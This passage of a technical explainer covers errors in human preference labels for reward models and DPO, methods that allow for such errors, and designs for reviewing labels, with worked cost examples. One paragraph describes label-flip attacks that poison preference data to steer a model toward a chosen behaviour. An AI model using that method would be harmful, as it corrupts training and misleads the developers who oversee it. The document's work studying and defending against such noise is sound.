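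A low rate of flagged labels can understate the errors. If the labellers prefer longer responses, a model can learn that preference and predict their labels well, so Cleanlab will flag few of them. It may also flag the labels of a careful person who chose the shorter response. The 3.6% for HelpSteer shows that its labels are consistent with the model's predictions, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than checking the labels themselves.

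Researchers can measure error more directly when a task has a known goal. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with a numerical reward in two datasets where a simulated robot hand handles a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward in 60% and 55% of cases. Guessing would have contradicted it in about 50%, so people may have valued something the reward didn't measure. The contradictions count as errors only if the reward is the right standard.

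### From the labels to the language model

Labelling errors matter mainly because of their effect on the language model that people eventually use. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) studied this effect in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained one small language model to summarise Reddit posts and another to hold helpful conversations, using direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

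To control the error rate, the researchers trained a large model on human preference pairs and treated its scores as the truth. They then generated new pairs and labelled them with three kinds of error. The first was random flips. The second used a version of the closeness formula to make errors more common on close pairs. The third added random noise to each response's score before comparing the scores. They judged the result by how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

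When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse.

The formula for random flips offers one explanation for the steeper fall. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% reduces the strength of the pattern in the labels from 0.8 to 0.6, which still leaves plenty for the model to learn from, but raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the strength from 0.2 to zero. By the same evidence, the difference between error rates of 11% and 14% in our cost comparison would probably reduce the win rate by less than 3 points, if the errors were random.

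At the same error rate, all three kinds of error did similar harm. This is slightly surprising, because errors on close pairs should matter less. One reason may be that an error rate of 30% requires mistakes on clearer pairs too. To reach that rate on the summarising task, Gao and colleagues had to make their simulated labeller so unreliable that it was right only 64% of the time on pairs with a quality gap of 1 point, compared with 99% at an error rate of 5%.

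None of the three kinds of error was one-sided, so the finding that the rate matters more than the type doesn't cover a shared preference for length. The judge also couldn't have detected such a preference, because it had learned from human labels and any habit those labellers shared would have become part of its standard.

Pan and colleagues later studied how labelling errors pass through a separate reward model into the language model trained with it. They trained reward models on noisy safety labels, using either standard training or their own method, SelectiveRM, and then used each to train language models. They used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to check whether the resulting models refused harmful requests. With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, SelectiveRM raised the safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one set of requests, from 0.217 to 0.268 on a second and from 0.658 to 0.684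 on a third. Allowing for errors evidently helped, but the comparison included no model trained on the clean labels, so we can't tell how much of the errors' effect the method removed.

Deliberate attacks are a more extreme example of errors that consistently favour one kind of response. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that flip a small, carefully selected set of labels to push a language model towards a chosen behaviour. Ordinary labellers do not intend this, but if they have a habit of always favouring the same kind of response, their errors are also concentrated where they reinforce each other.

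### Training methods that allow for errors

A common way to reduce the effect of wrong labels is label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If P is the model's predicted probability that the recorded winner is better, and α is a small number such as 0.1, the loss has the same form as the earlier one for vote shares, with 1 − α as the share:

−(1 − α) × ln P − α × ln(1 − P)

Under the ordinary loss, widening the score gap in the label's direction always lowers the loss on a pair, so the model can become extremely confident in a wrong label. With smoothing, the loss on a single pair is lowest when P is 1 − α. At α = 0.1, this is a probability of 90% and a score gap of 2.2, and any larger gap raises the loss.

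Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that softening the labels also helped with the 10% of pairs that had the largest gaps. Without softening, the reward model's training loss quickly fell to zero as the model learned superficial patterns. A developer with graded labels can also soften each grade by a different amount. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe one scheme that assigns a probability of 95% to the strongest preferences and 65% to the weakest. They object that people choose such numbers by hand, and propose a method that learns from the data how large a score gap each grade represents.

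Smoothing doesn't remove one-sided errors. Averaged over many labels, smoothing has the same effect on the loss as flipping a share α of them at random. In the length example, smoothing at α = 0.1 reduces the longer response's share from 58% to 56.4%, so the model still learns the wrong order, but with less confidence.

Other methods try to undo the flips. If a developer knows that 20% of labels flip at random and sees A win 68% of comparisons, she can calculate A's true share as (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 80%. Some noise-aware losses build this correction into training. In the length example, where 18% of labels are wrong, the same correction gives (0.58 − 0.18) / 0.64, or 62.5%, which is further from the true 40% than the uncorrected 58%. The correction fails because it assumes that errors are as likely to hurt the longer response as to help it.

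Filtering can also fail if labellers share a habit, because the labels that fit worst may be the right ones. SelectiveRM compares each label with the model's scores for similar texts and leaves out the worst fits. In Pan and colleagues' tests with 20% random flips, it reduced the average squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063, while a standard loss correction reduced it only to 0.080. But suppose the reward model in our example has learned only that longer responses win. Its scores will conflict with all 42 correct labels, which favour the shorter response, and match the 18 wrong ones. Reversing the suspicious labels, as in *Secrets of RLHF*, would be just as harmful here.

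Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may perform poorly when errors resemble a systematic pattern. The method still performed well when they flipped 20% of the labels in one direction between "good" and "bad" and 10% in the other. But they did not target the flips at long responses or any other recognisable kind of text, so the test gives little evidence about errors that come from habits labellers share.

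Some newer methods estimate a separate chance of error for each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets this chance depend on the content and on how the two responses relate to each other. This suits close pairs better than a single flip rate does, and in principle it could represent labellers who are swayed by length. But if the longer response wins 58% of the labels, labellers may be swayed by length, or people may simply prefer the longer response 58% of the time. To tell which, a developer needs information from outside the labels, such as a set of pairs with trustworthy answers. If those pairs show that labellers choose the longer response in 30% of the cases where the shorter one is better, and never make the opposite error, she can calculate that the longer response is better in (0.58 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 40%, of all pairs.

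The best training method can also depend on the error rate. Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry models with simpler classifiers trained on each response separately, labelled as a win or a loss. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. A developer who has paid for careful checking may therefore lose some of the benefit by using a method designed for noisy labels.

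### Errors in test sets

Errors in a test set don't change what a reward model learns, but they distort what its developer believes about it. Random flips shrink the differences between models, as in the earlier example where a 10-point difference in accuracy became a 6-point difference in scores. If a share t of the test labels is wrong at random, then

true accuracy = (test score − t) / (1 − 2t)

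If 25% of the test labels are wrong, for instance, a reward model that scores 70% is really right on 90% of pairs.

This affects the flipping experiments too. Shen and colleagues tested their models partly on pairs held back from the same public datasets, which presumably contain errors similar to those in the training pairs, so the fall in accuracy they measured there probably understates the true one.

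One-sided errors in test labels can lead a developer to choose the worse of two reward models. If the test set is the 100 comparisons from the length example, 18 of its labels wrongly favour the longer response. A reward model that judges every pair correctly scores 82%, while one that has learned the labellers' habit and makes the same 18 mistakes scores 100%. This is most likely to happen when the same people label the training and test pairs, because the model learns their habits from the training labels and is then scored against test labels that reflect the same habits.

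Replacing human labels with a language model's only helps if the model has different weaknesses from the human labellers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4's labels to clean their test pairs, which probably removed many slips. But Pan and colleagues note that language models used as judges can favour wordy answers even when those answers are factually wrong, so scores on a cleaned test set might still be higher for reward models that prefer longer answers.

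To find out which of two reward models is better, a developer needs to check only the test labels for pairs where the models disagree. Pairs where both models choose the same response add equally to both scores, whether the label is right or wrong. In the example, the models disagree on 18 of the 100 pairs. If careful people judge those 18 again without seeing the old labels or the models' choices, they will find that the model with the lower score was right every time.

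## Ways to reduce deference in review

Developers can change how a review works to reduce anchoring, deference to a colleague and deference to save effort. These changes often cost less than labelling every pair twice, but researchers have compared few of them with an ordinary open review.

### Choosing before the label appears

In blind-then-reveal review, the reviewer chooses a response before seeing the first label. The software locks her choice, then shows her the label and asks whether she wants to change her answer. The label can't anchor a choice she has already made. She may still defer at the second step, but both of her answers are recorded, so the project team can count how often she switches.

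The method costs nearly as much as double labelling, because the reviewer judges every pair from scratch and the developer saves only the cost of an arbiter. In the earlier example, the first labeller is wrong on 20% of pairs and the reviewer on 10%, and they disagree on 26%. If the reviewer always keeps her first choice, 10% of the final labels are wrong. Sending the disputed pairs to an arbiter who is wrong on 10% of them would reduce this to 4.6%, so a developer who has already paid for blind labels should probably pay for the arbiter too.

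Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, used blind-then-reveal to check automatic labels on the work of AI shopping agents. Six participants examined 100 records, with three participants per record. They first judged whether the agent had solved its task and whether it had noticed and checked a suspicious piece of data. After the software locked their answers, they saw the automatic labels with reasons and marked each label "agree", "disagree" or "unsure".

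In the blind stage, the participants' majority vote matched the automatic label on 76% of records for the first question and 87% for the second. After participants saw the labels, they agreed with them 84% and 89% of the time. These increases don't measure deference, because the blind figures count majority votes and the later ones count individual responses to an easier question. Some participants may also have had good reason to change their minds. In 22 of the 24 mismatches on the first question, people had accepted work that the automatic judge rejected, often because the judge applied a stricter standard, and reading its reasons may have made that standard clear.

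Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat the blind stage as their primary validation because the revealed reasons may have influenced the later answers. Nobody in the study saw the labels from the start, so it can't show how much deference the blind stage prevented.

In *Who Goes First?*, a radiology study, Lungren and colleagues (2022) showed some participants an AI system's findings at the start of a case and others only after they had recorded a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Having reviewers decide before seeing the first label should therefore improve the final labels when the reviewer is more accurate than the first labeller, and make them worse when she is less accurate. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where experts who decided first relied less on an AI's advice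 even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

Participants who committed first didn't spend longer on each case. The same may be true of careful preference reviewers, who have to read both responses anyway. But when these participants disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A preference project could avoid this by sending disagreements to an arbiter automatically.

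People seem to rarely follow wrong advice once they have recorded their own judgement. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Where the AI's score was wrong, experts revised 21% of their ratings, and 17% of those revisions (about 4% of the ratings) moved towards the wrong score. But the researchers had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, and the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

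*From Evidence to Decision* also describes a less demanding version, in which a recommendation appears only when the person asks for it. A preference reviewer could then judge easy pairs without seeing the first label, but she would probably ask for it on close pairs, where she is most likely to follow it.

### Making a change as easy as an approval

In forced choice, the reviewer has no "approve" button and must select A or B herself. Keeping the first label then takes as many clicks as changing it, so she has less reason to defer to save effort. The change takes very little work, but it doesn't prevent anchoring if the first label stays on the screen.

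Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, built forced choice into a tool that Singapore's government technology agency uses to evaluate AI applications. The reviewer sees a language model's suggested label, with the relevant claims highlighted, and must select a label from the full list of options. The team tested the tool's usability with eight users, who reviewed about 40 outputs. They did not compare forced choice with an approve button, so they did not measure whether it changes how often reviewers follow the suggested label.

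Indirect evidence suggests that forced choice has a modest benefit. Beck and colleagues found a weak tendency to leave errors unreported when a correction required extra typing. But in the parser experiment by Berzak and colleagues, reviewers had to delete a sign beside every word to approve it, and they still followed the first annotation about a third to half of the time. Forced choice can also lose its benefit if the form asks for a written reason only when the reviewer changes a label, so a project that wants reasons should ask for them whether or not the label changes.

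A project can reduce deference that comes from respect for the first labeller by hiding that person's name and mixing different labellers' work together. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time quickly form an opinion of that annotator. This is practical advice rather than an experimental result, but hiding names takes little effort.

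Telling reviewers which labels are doubtful is riskier. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), annotators corrected boxes that a model had drawn around objects in images. Those who were shown how uncertain the model was about each box worked better and faster than those who weren't, but they edited the more certain boxes less often. This saves time if the model's confidence is justified. But if a reward model has learned to prefer long answers and is confident in that preference, the cues would steer reviewers away from some of the most harmful errors.

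### Planted errors and golden questions

A developer can also test reviewers with pairs whose right answers she already knows, as the *Cheems* team did. She can use a planted error, showing the reviewer the wrong label to see whether he changes it, or a golden question, which has no label, to see whether he picks the right response.

Planted errors mainly address carelessness, since a reviewer who expects some wrong labels has a reason to check each one. Golden questions test whether a reviewer can judge the pairs. If 5% of the queue is test pairs, the project pays for about 5% more reviews, plus the cost of finding pairs whose correct answers are certain.

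Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend golden questions that have clear answers and look like ordinary work. They used a reward model to find preference pairs with an obvious winner. They asked 90 crowd-workers which response was safer in each of nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Half the workers saw these two unchanged, and the other half saw them with an added instruction, such as to select Response 2.

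| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, workers who passed both | Workers who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The unchanged pairs separated careful workers from careless ones somewhat better, but the gap of 11 points is less than one pair in seven. Every worker could earn a bonus of half the base pay for passing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work.

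Liu, Cai and colleagues also analyse how workers might respond to such a bonus. When there are more golden questions, a careful worker is almost certain to pass, and so can put in less effort until passing is in doubt again. The company therefore gains less from extra questions than ordinary statistics would suggest. By their formula, its loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, so going from 25 to 100 questions reduces the loss by a factor of only about 2.4.

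Catching planted errors on easy pairs is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch wrong labels on close pairs. In the earlier example, a reviewer whose judgement moved half a point towards the label followed half of the wrong labels on close pairs. He would still catch every planted error where he preferred the right response by at least one point.

Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their experts caught 55% of planted scores that were wrong by 4 points, 41% of those wrong by 3 and 29% of those wrong by 2. Overall, they caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. The researchers excluded planted errors where the experts' blind ratings were inconclusive, so these figures may overstate how well experts would catch subtle mistakes.

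Planting harder errors doesn't solve the problem, because close pairs reveal little about a person's care. Liu, Wang and colleagues give a formula for how often an annotator will agree with an expert:

chance of agreement = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

Here η is the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully rather than by guessing, p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers response A, and q is the chance that the expert does. If p and q are both 95%, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% for an annotator who always guesses. If both are 60%, the careful annotator agrees only 52% of the time, and telling the two annotators apart would take thousands of pairs.

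Hard test questions are also more likely to have wrong answer keys. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) planted flaws in machine-learning experiment designs and asked AI models to choose the sounder of two versions. Reviewers with graduate training then made the same choice blind, and afterwards saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real. They confirmed 93% of the flaws that at least two of the three strongest models had found, but only 66% of those that all three had missed. In most of the rejected cases, the reviewers agreed that the design had changed but did not agree that it was clearly worse.

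### A mixed plan for 10,000 pairs

A developer can estimate d by comparing reviewers' answers with and without the first label. This requires no answer key, so it can be done on ordinary work, including close pairs.

Suppose she has one label on each of 10,000 pairs. Of these, 5,000 concern facts or code, 3,000 are general chat, and 2,000 differ mainly in tone. She has reviewers label a random 5% of each type blind, with an arbiter settling disputes. The same reviewers openly check another random 15%, using forced choice and with names hidden. Here are invented results:

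| Type of pair | Disagreed with hidden label | Overturned visible label | d, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and code | 40 of 250 (16%) | 102 of 750 (13.6%) | 0.15 (0 to 0.39) |
| General chat | 36 of 150 (24%) | 81 of 450 (18%) | 0.25 (0 to 0.47) |
| Tone | 36 of 100 (36%) | 54 of 300 (18%) | 0.50 (0.29 to 0.65) |
| All | 112 of 500 (22.4%) | 237 of 1,500 (15.8%) | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.42) |

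The intervals are wide and overlap, so d alone is weak evidence that reviewers defer more on tone. But reviewers also disagree more with hidden labels on tone, and the two effects compound. If reviewers openly checked all 9,500 pairs outside the blind sample, they would leave in place about 627 labels that they would not have chosen themselves, 342 of them among the 1,900 tone pairs. Some of those labels would be right, but tone is clearly where independent labels would change the most.

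She therefore double-labels all the remaining tone pairs, including the 300 that reviewers have already checked, and uses open review for the other two types. In total, the plan needs 10,000 first labels, 2,400 blind second labels, 796 arbitrations and 7,900 open reviews. The table gives the cost as a multiple of one ordinary label, assuming everyone earns the same and an arbitration takes as long as a label.

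| Time per review, as a share of labelling time | Open review of everything | Mixed plan | Double labelling of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13,000 | 15,566 | 22,240 |
| 50% | 15,000 | 17,146 | 22,240 |
| 80% | 18,000 | 19,516 | 22,240 |

The mixed plan takes between 12% and 30% less work than double labelling everything. Most of the extra work compared with open review comes from the tone pairs. When a review takes half as long as a label, the blind sample adds 362 units, or about 2% of the total.

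The saving can disappear if reviewers are expensive. Suppose reviewers and arbiters earn three times as much as labellers. Suppose also that ordinary labellers provide the second labels on tone pairs outside the blind sample, and that they disagree as often as the reviewers did. If a review takes half as long as labelling a pair, the mixed plan then costs 27,638, compared with 26,720 for double labelling everything. The mixed plan is cheaper only if a review takes less than about 46% as long as labelling a pair.

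If the labels on tone are supposed to record what the public likes, the developer should keep both votes and skip the arbiter on those pairs. This would also save at least 684 arbitrations.

If she wants a more precise estimate for tone, she may hide the labels on extra tone pairs. The combined sample would contain too many tone pairs, so she would have to weight each type by its share of the full dataset. Ebadian and colleagues did this when they checked a sample that contained too many hard items. Reviewers confirmed 79% of the sampled items, but after weighting, the estimate for the whole benchmark was 86%, with an interval of 81% to 91%. To estimate d, she should weight the disagreement and overturn rates before dividing one by the other. Averaging the three values of d in the table by type would give 0.25 instead of 0.29.

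She should also keep hiding a few labels as the work continues, because reviewers may check less carefully after several weeks.
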